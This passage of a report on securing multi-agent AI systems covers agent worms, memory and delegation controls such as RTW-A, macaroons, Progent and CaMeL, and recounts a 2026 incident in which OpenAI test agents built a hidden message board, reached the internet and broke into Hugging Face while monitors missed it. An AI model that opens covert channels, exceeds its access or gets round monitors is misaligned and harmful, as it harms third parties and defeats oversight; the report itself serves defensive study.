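In the dense network, making 19 of 20 attempts fail slowed the spread less than threefold, because each node had many other chances. Changing the layout to a ring slowed it much more. The simulation suggests that a limit on messages is most useful when agents also have few contacts and someone uses the extra time to clean up the compromised agents.

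A platform can limit new agents by refusing some requests to start them or by capping total activations. If each agent makes b attempts to start others like itself, and the platform approves each with probability p, then bp acts as the reproduction number, and the population can grow without end only when bp is above 1. With eight attempts per agent, this happens only if the platform approves more than one in eight. At bp = 1.1, 21% of Takashita's simulated populations reached 100,000 agents, even though the platform had refused most requests. At bp = 2, about 90% reached that size without a cap on activations, but a cap of 4,096 total activations contained every population. The cap would also stop a legitimate job that needed more activations.

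### Limits on what persists

Ordinary permissions can stop instructions from persisting or from spreading, but they take useful abilities away from the agent. Zha and Wang tried four settings on one framework:

| Permissions | Instructions persist | Instructions spread |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes |
| No messaging | Yes | No |
| No file writing | No | Yes |
| Minimal | No | No |

The minimal setting also prevented the agent from doing its legitimate work. Narrower controls restrict particular files or particular kinds of text.

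**Write controls.** The start-up file is the most valuable file to protect, because instructions saved there spread in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for other files. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' paired meetings, 88% of newly compromised agents had saved the instructions in the start-up file, so the average rate of spread was 0.88 × 55% + 0.12 × 17%, or about 50%.

If the shop made the start-up file read-only, the attack would have to spread through ordinary files, where it succeeds 17% of the time. A compromised agent with five contacts would then compromise 0.85 others on average instead of 2.5, so the outbreak would tend to die out. This is only an estimate, because the experiment did not test a read-only start-up file, and an attacker could write new texts for ordinary files. The drawback is that the agent could no longer change its own start-up instructions, which hardly matters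 for a support agent but does matter for a personal assistant meant to learn its owner's habits.

**Expiry.** The platform can delete each stored note after a set time. This limits how long hidden instructions remain available for a model to read, but the agent also loses useful notes, such as a customer's preferred delivery time. That time should run from when the text first arrived. In Lee and Tiwari's simulated town, each retrieval reset a memory's recency score, so instructions that agents frequently retrieved kept counting as recent. Copies should keep the original expiry date, or an agent could keep a note past that date by rewriting it.

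A **provenance label** records where a piece of text came from, such as a member of staff, a customer or another agent. The platform has to attach the label, since a hijacked agent could attach a false one. If an agent writes a summary after reading a customer's ticket, the summary should carry the customer's label as well. The label is useful only if the platform has a rule about what may happen to text from that source.

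### The temporal re-entry defence

Zha and Wang combined these controls in a defence called RTW-A. It is meant to break the sequence they found in agent worms:

W(f, t₁) → R(f, t₂) → A(t₃), where t₁ < t₂ < t₃

W is a write of untrusted text to a file or other store f, R is a later read that loads the text into a model's context, and A is a high-risk action, such as messaging another agent, running code or changing a permission. Each step may be legitimate alone, so ordinary permissions do not stop the sequence.

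RTW-A treats exposed and opaque reads differently. An exposed read gives the text to a model or to another component that acts on it. An opaque read gives it only to an ordinary program, which returns a limited result such as "valid format" or an error code. Opaque reads remain available, so a program can still check or compile a file that no model may safely read.

The defence breaks the sequence at a different step for each kind of text:

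- **Start-up files that define the agent's identity and policies:** the agent cannot write to them while it is running. Changes arrive only through a trusted route, such as a signed update from an administrator.
- **Notes for a current task:** the agent gets permission to write them for a fixed period. They cannot contain future tool calls or changes to permissions.
- **Long-term memory:** anything the agent wants to remember first goes into a store of candidates, which the platform does not load into later sessions.
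- **Ordinary files:** the agent may write them, but the platform labels them as tainted if their content comes from an untrusted source. It refuses an exposed read of a tainted file while the agent has high-risk tools available.
- **Outside text that the agent has to read:** the agent may read the web page, email or message, but the platform then marks its session as contaminated and blocks high-risk actions or asks for approval.

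The model may propose a memory but cannot approve it. A proposed memory moves to the trusted store only if it fits a set structure, comes from an allowed source, applies to an allowed range of uses, and has a level of authority and a lifetime below set maximums. "Customer 4127 prefers morning deliveries" could fit the structure, while "copy this message to every colleague" could not.

Suppose the support agent reads a ticket with hidden instructions to pass themselves on. The platform marks the session as contaminated. If the agent tries to change its start-up file, the write fails. If it saves the instructions in an ordinary file, the platform labels the file and later refuses to load it into a session that can send messages. If it tries to message the refund agent straight away, the platform blocks the message or asks a person to approve it.

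The session stays contaminated until the platform resets it or a check outside the model, never the model itself, clears the text. One such check extracts a small, fixed piece of information. For example, a program could copy the order number from the ticket, confirm that the order exists and pass the number to the refund agent.

Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence under RTW-A. Untrusted text either returns from a file, in which case the platform refuses the exposed read, or arrives from outside, in which case the platform blocks the high-risk action. The proof follows almost directly from these rules, so the guarantee is only as good as its four assumptions:

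- The platform controls every exposed read and every high-risk action.
- Labels stay with the stored text across sessions, even if someone renames the file.
- The platform can tell which files were clean at the start.
- Only a check outside the model can clear a label.

The first assumption fails if the agent can open files through a route the platform doesn't control. Zha and Wang acknowledge that systems with direct file access would need further operating-system controls. The proof also assumes that the platform denies high-risk actions, but the design lets a person approve them, and a tired reviewer might let a worm through.

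In tests on one of the three frameworks, RTW-A blocked all the attacks that Zha and Wang had demonstrated. They report that agents could still answer users, read files, update memory and send authorised messages. However, they don't say how many attempts they made, what share of legitimate actions RTW-A blocked or how much delay it added, and they report no test against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

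The missing figures on honest work matter most for agents like the support agent, which reads a stranger's text in every session. All its sessions would count as contaminated, and every email to a customer is a high-risk action, so every reply would need approval. If the shop answers 200 tickets a day and each approval takes a minute, someone would spend more than three hours a day approving replies. The shop could avoid most of this by letting a program clear replies that go only to the ticket's author and contain no attachments, but it would then be relying on that program. For an agent that mainly works on its owner's files, approvals would take much less time.

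### Defences that inspect or label text

Some defences add something to the text or check it, without changing the links or files. They are much easier to install than RTW-A.

Lee and Tiwari's LLM Tagging puts the sending agent's name before each message so that the next agent can tell the message from a user's request. They tested it alone and with older defences. One, marking, inserts a symbol into the text to separate agents' words from the user's. Another, the instruction defence, tells agents never to modify the user's instructions. A third, the sandwich, places the user's instructions around the other agent's message.

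Cohen, Bitton and Nassi proposed a detector called Virtual Donkey along with the Morris-II worm. A worm has to reproduce itself, so a detector can look for that reproduction even when the harmful request is new.

Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph warning agents about "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves" to the start-up file. The table compares these defences with RTW-A.

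| Defence | Measured effect | False alarms or lost work | Attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Tagging alone | Attack success fell by only 5% | Not reported | Handwritten attacks only |
| Marking alone | No attacks succeeded at first | Not reported | 76% of attacks succeeded |
| Marking with LLM Tagging | No attacks succeeded | Not reported | Unclear |
| Virtual Donkey | Detected all worms in the main test | 1.5% of harmless cases flagged | Tested on unfamiliar worms |
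| Warning in the start-up file | No spread in the main comparison | Not reported | Held against texts optimised to beat it |
| RTW-A | Blocked every demonstrated attack | Not reported | Not reported |

Marking appeared to work perfectly until Lee and Tiwari changed the attack, and then it let through three-quarters of attempts. This is the best argument for testing defences against an attacker who adapts. Adding tagging cut the attack success rate to 3% with the instruction defence and 16% with the sandwich defence, although the sandwich defence alone stopped almost nothing. But Lee and Tiwari wrote all the attacks by hand, and they expect that automatically generated ones could get past such defences. They also used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are now old models.

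At a false positive rate of 1.5%, Virtual Donkey would raise about 1,500 false alarms daily in a shop whose agents handle 100,000 messages a day. A detector of copied text would also have trouble with worms whose wording changes as agents pass them on. Zha and Wang developed texts that kept their effect after another agent summarised them.

The warning is the best-supported text-based defence, because the researchers tried to defeat it and failed. Many of the warned agents also persuaded their compromised partners to remove the instructions from their start-up files, which helped clean up the outbreak. A milder measure, telling agents that their partners came from a public network, substantially reduced the spread but did not stop it.

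There are still good reasons not to rely on the warning alone. Most of the experiments used two small models, and the researchers describe their method of optimising texts as adequate, not as strong as possible. They don't report how often a warned agent rejects an honest request, such as a recall notice that every agent should pass on. The warning also targets text that spreads, so it may not help against a message that hijacks one agent to steal from the shop. An agent that can edit its start-up file can also delete the warning, so the shop should make the file read-only.

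Unlike a refused link, a warning or a tag depends on the model's judgement, which an attacker can try to change with more text. The shop should therefore use text-based defences on the links it has to keep open, but not treat them as a reason to open more.

### Containing what a system could reach

Restricting traffic to permitted links protects the shop only if it knows which links exist. Containment should cover every path the system could use. Takashita argues that when connections change, it is unsafe to rely on a list made by watching the system for a while, because the list includes only the links used so far.

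Suppose the shop has two support agents, A and B, and two finance agents, C and D. In even hours, A exchanges messages with B, and C with D. In odd hours, A exchanges messages with C, and B with D. The owner wants to keep the support agents separate from the finance agents. Takashita uses three measures, which the example makes concrete:

- The instantaneous cut is the number of links that cross the boundary at one moment. It is 0 in even hours and 2 in odd hours.
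- The temporal cut is the number of different links that cross it at any time in the cycle. It is 2.
- The time-aware cost is the average number of links that a defender has to block at any moment if the defender knows the schedule. It is 1.

An owner who checks in an even hour finds nothing to block, yet instructions can travel from A to D in two hours.

To separate two halves of a larger network, a defender may have to block thousands more links than usually connect them at any one time. Takashita simulated 16,384 nodes, each with one link at a time, on a schedule that repeats every 14 steps. No links connected the two halves 93% of the time, but a defender who didn't know the schedule had to block 8,192 links to keep the halves apart. When Takashita added a permanent ring of links, a defender typically saw 2 links between the halves and had to block 8,194.

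Containment improved only in proportion to the time spent watching. A defender that watched half the cycle and blocked every crossing link it saw contained the spread in 55% of trials. Watching part of the cycle gives no protection if the system can choose when to open a link, because it can open the link after the defender stops watching. A defender that knew the exact schedule needed only 585 blocks on average, but containment failed completely if its clock was one step late.

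Takashita also found that, on the real internet, the number of links that had crossed a boundary over two years was only 1.5 to 2 times the number visible on a typical day, after adjusting for growth. Past links are therefore a fair guide in a network that changes slowly, but a poor one in a network designed to rewire itself. Multi-agent systems that choose partners during a job may be closer to the self-rewiring kind, but Takashita did not measure the message links of any such system.

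A deny-list names what a program must not use and permits everything else, including anything left off the list by mistake. The safety tests for Takashita's trading application searched the source code of its AI module for forbidden names. One name on the list, meant to catch orders, appeared nowhere in the code, and the functions that placed and sold orders were not on the list.

Takashita replaced the deny-list with a map that declares which dangerous functions each entry point may reach. A checker follows the calls through the code and reports an error if an entry point can reach a function the map does not allow, or if the code contains a destination the map leaves out. Takashita planted eight security holes to compare the methods. The deny-list caught two and the checker caught all eight. For example, the deny-list missed a dangerous call that went through a helper function, because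 it searched only one file.

Takashita had a commercial coding agent list its own tools in one session and classify what each could do. It listed 143 tools, of which 43 were visible at the start and 100 appeared only after a search. The 43 initially visible tools covered all ten kinds of effect in the inventory, such as writing files, publishing and starting other agents.

One of the visible tools was a shell, which can run almost any command. Takashita calculated what would happen if an operator removed every tool named for a given effect, except the shell. Five of the ten effects would still be possible: writing files, starting processes, reaching the network, changing the code repository and reading secrets. The other five, such as publishing or contacting a person, needed credentials that the shell did not have. Withholding credentials therefore prevented effects more reliably than removing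 named tools.

Six of the ten effects could also leave something behind after the agent's memory was reset, such as a change to the repository, a message or a scheduled future session. By Takashita's count, removing the network tools would prevent none of these six. That count concerns named tools, and physically cutting the connection would presumably stop the agent from publishing.

The inventory is a useful example, but it does not assess agents in general. It covers one session of one product, the agent judged its own tools from their descriptions, and it leaves out any permission checks on individual calls.

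### The cost of isolation

If an operator closes every path an agent could misuse, the agent can no longer do its job. Takashita makes this point about the six lasting channels, which the coding agent also needs for its work. Xu and colleagues found that groups lost abilities in the same way when G-Safeguard isolated agents whose roles the group needed.

An operator therefore has to decide for each path whether to close it or restrict it. The shop can close the route from its secure store to its public website with almost no disruption, because no legitimate task uses it. The link from the support agent to the refund agent has to stay open, so the shop needs a fixed format, a cap and a watchdog there.

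A map of possible paths can also be incomplete. When Takashita ran the checker on a second program, a note-taking application, it reported three entry points that could reach dangerous functions, but there were 11. Only then did Takashita discover that the checker did not recognise two code features, which the first program had not used. Takashita wrote both programs as well as the checker, so other people's software may well reveal more gaps.

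For this reason, an operator still has to watch for links that are not on the list of permitted links. The list makes this easier, because any attempt to use another link is worth checking, even if it turns out to be a configuration mistake. But the message software cannot record notes that agents leave for each other in a shared file or on an outside website, so the operator also has to compare file and network logs with the list.

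## How can delegation be limited so that authority does not spread with the task?

Even when the shop restricts the messages and memory its agents share, the support agent still has to ask the refund agent for payments. The refund agent pays with its own authority, which covers every order, so whoever controls the request can use that authority without holding it. The shop can prevent this by attaching a narrow permission to each task and having the payment service check it.

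### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded statistics about its use. Users could tell the compiler which file to write debugging output to. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the company lost its billing information.

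The compiler's code had been correct until someone gave it access to the directory. It then had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to indicate which one applied to which file. Hardy's solution is a capability, a token that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

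Like the compiler, the refund agent uses its own permission, because an order number only identifies the order. With capabilities, the ticketing software would issue a token for one order when the customer who placed it opens a ticket. The support agent would pass on the token, and the payment service would refuse any refund without one. A hijacked support agent would have no tokens for the forty other orders, so it could not get them refunded even if the refund agent accepted its requests.

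### Hijacked orchestrators

An orchestrator can be a confused deputy too. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In such systems, one agent reads outside content and reports back, and the system uses the report to decide which agent acts next. Hostile content can therefore arrive as a trusted agent's report.

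A malicious web page led the systems to run harmful code in 45% to 64% of attempts on average, depending on the framework and type of orchestrator. These averages may be too low, because the paper's figures for individual models average 67% to 77% for the three AutoGen set-ups. Some combinations of model and orchestrator ran the harmful code every time. Older prompt injection attacks succeeded in at most 1% of attempts.

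The models' caution did not prevent this. GPT-4o never ran such code when asked directly, but it did so in 58% to 90% of the hijacking attempts. In some runs, one agent refused and the others found a way to finish the attack. All four models in the tests date from 2024, and newer ones may resist better. An operator can limit the damage without relying on the model. Summarising a web page does not require running code, so if the permissions for that task exclude it, a deceived orchestrator's attempt to run code will fail.

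### Passing on a subset

Narrowing, also called attenuation, means that each handover passes on only a subset of the holder's permissions. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states four conditions for a parent delegation p and the child delegation c made from it:

Perm(c) ⊆ Perm(p)
Scope(c) ⊆ Scope(p)
B(c) ≤ B_remaining(p)
t_end(c) ≤ t_end(p)

Perm is the set of permitted actions, Scope is the set of resources they apply to, B is the budget, and t_end is the time the permission expires. Software has to compare scopes by meaning, since "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records". An agent that needs broader permissions than its parent holds has to get a new grant from an independent authority.

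These conditions limit what a confused deputy can do. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines the authority at the end of a delegation chain as the intersection of all the permissions along it. Even if the refund agent can pay up to £500 on any order, when it acts for a support agent that can refund only up to £100 on one order, it can pay only up to £100 on that order.

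Each subset of permissions should also fit the subtask. For example, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that an agent retrieving documents for a summary should not inherit permission to edit them. The review found that several proposals favour narrowing permissions at every step, but calls this a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

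### A refund chain with macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a credential whose authority can only be narrowed when it is passed on. A macaroon is a token that carries conditions, called caveats. Its holder can add a caveat without contacting the service that issued the token, but cannot remove one.

The method relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key. The payment service starts with a secret key K and a random identifier n, and each caveat uses the previous code as its key:

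s₀ = HMAC(K, n)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount ≤ 500")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ 100")
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "amount ≤ 50")

The token contains n, the caveats and only the latest code. Although s₃ is computed from s₂, an agent that has only s₃ cannot recover s₂. If that agent deletes the last caveat, the code no longer matches the one the payment service computes from K. Adding "amount ≤ 500" again doesn't help either, because every caveat has to hold.

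The shop could use such a chain to refund the broken kettle:

| Holder | Largest refund | Orders covered | Expires after | Further delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | £500 | All orders with open tickets | 8 hours | Two more steps |
| Support agent | £100 | Orders in this ticket | 1 hour | One more step |
| Refund agent | £50 | The kettle order | 10 minutes | None |

The £30 refund for the kettle satisfies every caveat. A request for £80 is within the first two limits but exceeds the third, so the payment service rejects it. The service also rejects a £30 refund on another customer's order.

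The ban on further delegation needs an extra check, because a basic macaroon works for whoever presents it and the refund agent could give a copy to another agent. The last caveat therefore has to name the refund agent and require proof that the presenter holds that agent's secret key. The refund agent could still make a payment at another agent's request, but only on the kettle order and only up to £50.

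A caveat can also require proof from a different service. The shop could require confirmation from the ticketing software that the order belongs to the ticket, so that the payment service doesn't have to rely on the support agent's claim.

### Progent

Macaroons enforce limits but do not determine what the limits should be. *CAPMAS* (2026), which applies macaroons to multi-agent systems, argues that no finite list of permissions can capture everything people might ask for in ordinary language. It therefore searches for suitable restrictions rather than trying to derive a perfect set.

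Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the limits for each task and ordinary software enforce them. Their system, also called Progent, works as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any outside content, a model writes a policy from the user's request. The policy lists which tools the agent may use and with which arguments.
2. A program checks every tool call against the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.
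3. After a call, a model decides whether the policy may need to change, without seeing the call's result. If so, it then reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that checks logical statements, compares the two policies. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise, it needs approval.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list emailed by Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the agent also needs tools to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post messages. Adding these tools to the policy requires approval. Once the agent has found the name, the policy narrows automatically to allow messages only to that person. If one of the emails contains injected instructions to forward the inbox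 to a stranger, the call fails because no rule allows it.

The table gives the attack success rate on AgentDojo, the benchmark of injected text used earlier to test declared rules. GPT-4o was both the agent and the policy writer.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
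| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten types of agent, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate tools, and hand-written rules stopped them all. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person could plausibly review all of those.

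Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a system with a coordinator and six specialist agents, where it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. This shows that Progent can protect a group's connection to the outside world. But one policy covered the whole system, so the test did not show whether Progent can also narrow permissions between the group's members.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hostile text in a tool's result could lead the model to loosen the policy. Progent's solver detects any loosening, but detection helps only if a person or a fixed rule then rejects the change.

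### CaMeL

Progent's rules concern tools and their arguments. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues developed in 2025, also tracks where each piece of data came from. It first turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter carries out the plan and labels each value with its source. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks whether the policy allows data from those sources to go to that tool.

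For a refund, the plan might be to read the ticket, extract the order number, look up the order and pay the customer. Text in the ticket could change the order number, but it could not add a step that emails the customer list to a stranger. The shop could also require payment details to come from the order record, so that the interpreter would reject a bank account number taken from the ticket.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that a sandbox (an isolated environment) that permits email also permits a plausible email containing stolen data, while CaMeL can reject that email because of where the data came from. The paper adds that Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove how information will flow through a plan, so it recommends a simpler language designed for security.

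CaMeL's protection makes agents much less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) measured how many legitimate tasks agents completed when they were not under attack, and how often the attacks it generated succeeded.

| Model | Honest tasks, no defence | Honest tasks, CaMeL | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
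| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The agents failed to complete between a third and three-fifths of the tasks they could otherwise complete. With GPT-5.4-mini, CaMeL prevented about 7 attacks per 100 attempts, but the agent completed about 25 fewer tasks per 100. That trade-off is not worthwhile for an agent that sorts newsletters, but it may be for one that moves large sums. A plan made in advance probably works best for routine jobs like refunds. It is less suited to Alice's to-do list, because the agent can't plan the steps until it has read the email.

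CaMeL has an advantage when attackers plant false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that injected instructions almost never worked in its tests, even with no defence. Planted data succeeded in 22.2% to 50.0% of attempts against every defence tested except a strict version of CaMeL, which stopped it completely.

### Limits on depth, numbers and budgets

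An agent can delegate to several others at once, so limits on each handover are not enough. Suppose the coordinating agent has £500 left to spend and gives two support agents £300 each. Each budget is smaller than the coordinating agent's, but together they exceed it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires the child agents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent agent's remaining budget. The software has to check the balance and deduct the money in a single operation, because otherwise it could approve two simultaneous requests against the same £500.

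Macaroons alone cannot enforce a total. The caveat "amount ≤ 50" applies to each refund, so the refund agent could present the same token forty times and pay out £2,000. The payment service has to keep a running total or accept each token only once. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes doing both, by reserving the amount against per-transaction and overall limits and then issuing a single-use credential.

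The number of agents can also grow very quickly. If every agent may start b others and the chain may be d steps long, the largest possible total is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

If each agent delegates to five sub-agents and delegation goes three steps deep, the total is 156 agents, including the first. Limiting the depth to two steps reduces the total to 31. *AgentCap* (2026) sets the maximum depth separately for each pair of agent types and refuses any delegation that no rule explicitly allows. The shop could let a support agent delegate to a refund agent but not to another support agent. It should also cap the total number of agents per job, though this might stop a large, legitimate job before it finishes.

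An agent may be competent to do a task but a poor judge of who else should do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes separate permissions for what an agent may grant to others. It also suggests stopping points in long delegation chains, where an agent must either accept liability for everything done further down the chain or ask a person for new authority. An agent can't compensate anyone for a loss, so asking a person is the more useful option unless a company accepts liability for the agent.

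### Identity and revocation

If twenty support agents share one account, the payment log shows which account requested a false refund but not which agent. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose three linked tokens to solve this:

- **A user token** identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- **An agent token** identifies the particular agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
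- **A delegation token**, signed by the user, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.

A service that receives a request can check all three tokens to see which agent is acting, for whom and within what limits. The tokens can't reveal that an agent has been hijacked, but the shop can use them to find everything the agent did and withdraw only that agent's access.

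Withdrawing access has to affect the whole chain, or agents further down will keep using permissions they got from a compromised agent. Each time an agent uses its token, *AgentCap* checks every link's signature, limits and revocation status, and never relies on an earlier result. If the shop revokes the support agent's token, the refund agent's token for that ticket fails too, while tokens for other tickets continue to work.

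Revocation may still take time to reach every service. Suppose the payment service updates its list of revoked tokens every five minutes, and a hijacked agent makes a request every ten seconds. The agent can make up to 30 more requests after staff revoke its token. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short-lived permissions and live checks for high-risk actions. But with live checks, refunds stop whenever the revocation service is down. Short-lived permissions can expire without that service, and Birgisson and colleagues note that macaroons take so little computation to issue that each can be valid for only a few seconds.

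Tomašev and colleagues suggest invalidating tokens throughout a chain as soon as an anomaly detector raises an alarm. Because such alarms are often false, the shop should invalidate tokens only in one ticket's chain, not for every support agent. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) describes a way to restrict a downstream agent's authority before anyone revokes its credentials. The shop could use this to block refunds on a suspicious ticket while staff investigate. Neither measure recovers money that the refund agent has already paid out.

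### What companies can already use

South and colleagues propose their agent and delegation tokens as extensions to two mature login standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 is widely used and lets, for example, a calendar application read a user's flight bookings without the user's airline password. OpenID Connect adds proof of identity.

Common agent protocols do less to support narrowing authority. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, gives a caller full use of a tool and has no built-in way to restrict the caller to, say, reading one folder. They propose adding tokens based on macaroons, as an illustration rather than a finished design. A company that uses MCP today has to put its own check between the agent and the tool, as Progent does. Shi and colleagues have connected Progent to existing products such as LangChain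 and the OpenAI Agents SDK, but only in tests.

Payment protocols are more developed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates, which record what a user has authorised an agent to buy and can cap the amount. *Provable Authority* also lists a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe and a Visa protocol that identifies agents to merchants, but it doesn't report how widely businesses use any of them. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a proposal for signed records of each handover in delegation chains that start with a person. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that has not become a standard.

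### Harm within the permissions a task needs

Narrowing an agent's permissions cannot stop it from misusing one that its task requires. If injected text persuades the support agent that a working kettle is broken, the refund agent can pay £30 on the right order with a valid token. The limits keep the loss small, but the refund is still wrong. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in Progent. If an attacker tricks an agent into favouring one of several products, Progent cannot prevent the purchase, because the agent is allowed to buy any of them. Progent also doesn't check what an agent writes to its user, so a hijacked agent could still give a customer false advice.

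Tomašev and colleagues point out that an attacker can also divide a harmful goal into subtasks that each look legitimate. The stolen payment key passed through three agents in this way. Narrowing the deployment agent's permission for that job to exclude the payment key would have stopped the theft. If the job had required the key, the shop would still have needed its rule that nothing from the secure store may reach the public website.

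## What did the monitors see when OpenAI's agents opened their own channel in 2026?

OpenAI's monitoring tools raised three alerts before the company discovered, on 20 July 2026, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The first alert was about network scanning, the second about a crashed service, and the third about unusual use of internal accounts. None was about the messages that more than a thousand agents were exchanging, although OpenAI had meant to isolate those agents from one another.

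OpenAI published its technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research.

### A package service becomes a message board

The agents worked in separate sandboxes, some in training and some in tests. OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, a service that stores software packages, so that the agents could get the packages they needed without contacting the public internet. Many of the agents shared a login that let them write to the service as well as read from it.

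On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note on the package service asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to write their own. By 26 May, agents had also used a weakness in the service to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

On an interaction graph, every agent had a permitted link to the package service and no link to any other agent. Two permitted links nevertheless made a path that the design did not intend:

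agent → package service → agent

As with the shop's stolen payment key, a defender would have needed a rule about the whole path, such as "no agent may read what another agent has written".

In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the service, and on 4 July their heavy traffic brought it down. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a fresh copy, which erased the messages. OpenAI also removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the weak points it had found and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. Tests resumed on 7 July.

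By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, agents were leaving messages again, this time in the names of directories. Wijk and colleagues found that the board that became the main one started at about 23:00. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it. Agents could create directories with only the minimal permissions for installing packages, so removing the shared login had not stopped them from leaving messages.

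The clean-up had also left the agents' habits in place, because wiping a store removes the instructions saved in it but not behaviour a model has already learned. According to OpenAI, the model behind most of the agents had trained during the weeks when the first board existed, and training had sometimes rewarded improvised collaboration.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a given weakness to break into a program. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, that lacked the usual safeguards.

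The attack began early on 11 July, when an agent obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single worker to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these runs, but don't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Neither account says a monitor at OpenAI ended the attack.

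### Who saw each signal

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI reports no intervention, and the activity continued |
| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep, a search for machines that accept connections | Security responders | They traced it to an ExploitGym run, which on-call staff let continue |
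| 5 July | Alert after the package service went down | Incident responders | They found the compromise, rebuilt the service and allowed tests to resume two days later |
| 8–13 July | No alert reported | Nobody at OpenAI | The board grew and the attack took place |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual identity-related activity by accounts linked to the package service | Security responders | They stopped the runs that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

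Detection plainly failed only from 8 to 13 July. OpenAI had no behavioural monitor on these tests. Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, quotes Harry Booth as saying that models under evaluation run on a separate system that OpenAI doesn't monitor by default. OpenAI's report is consistent with this, since it describes the company's earlier monitoring as focused on internal coding work.

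In May, by contrast, people saw the key fact, the internet access. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, emphasise that OpenAI knew of it more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI's report doesn't mention the team raising the matter with anyone who could stop the training run.

The responders on 27 June also correctly worked out that the agents were using the package service both as an improvised message board and as a route into the network, but then made the wrong decision. ExploitGym tasks involve breaking into software, so a network scan may have looked like part of the assignment, much as authorised testers set off most of Snowflake's alarms. But the agents' assignment covered a particular target program, not OpenAI's own network.

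The alert on 5 July came nine days after agents had gained administrator rights, and only because the agents had overloaded the service. Responders then repaired the software faults, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or see its importance, even though other responders had identified it eight days earlier. This failure to pass information on helps explain why OpenAI let agents run again on a service where they could still leave messages.

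The alert of 19 July was triggered by separate activity against OpenAI's own systems, not by the attack on Hugging Face, which had begun eight days earlier. Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own incident, which it had announced on 16 July.

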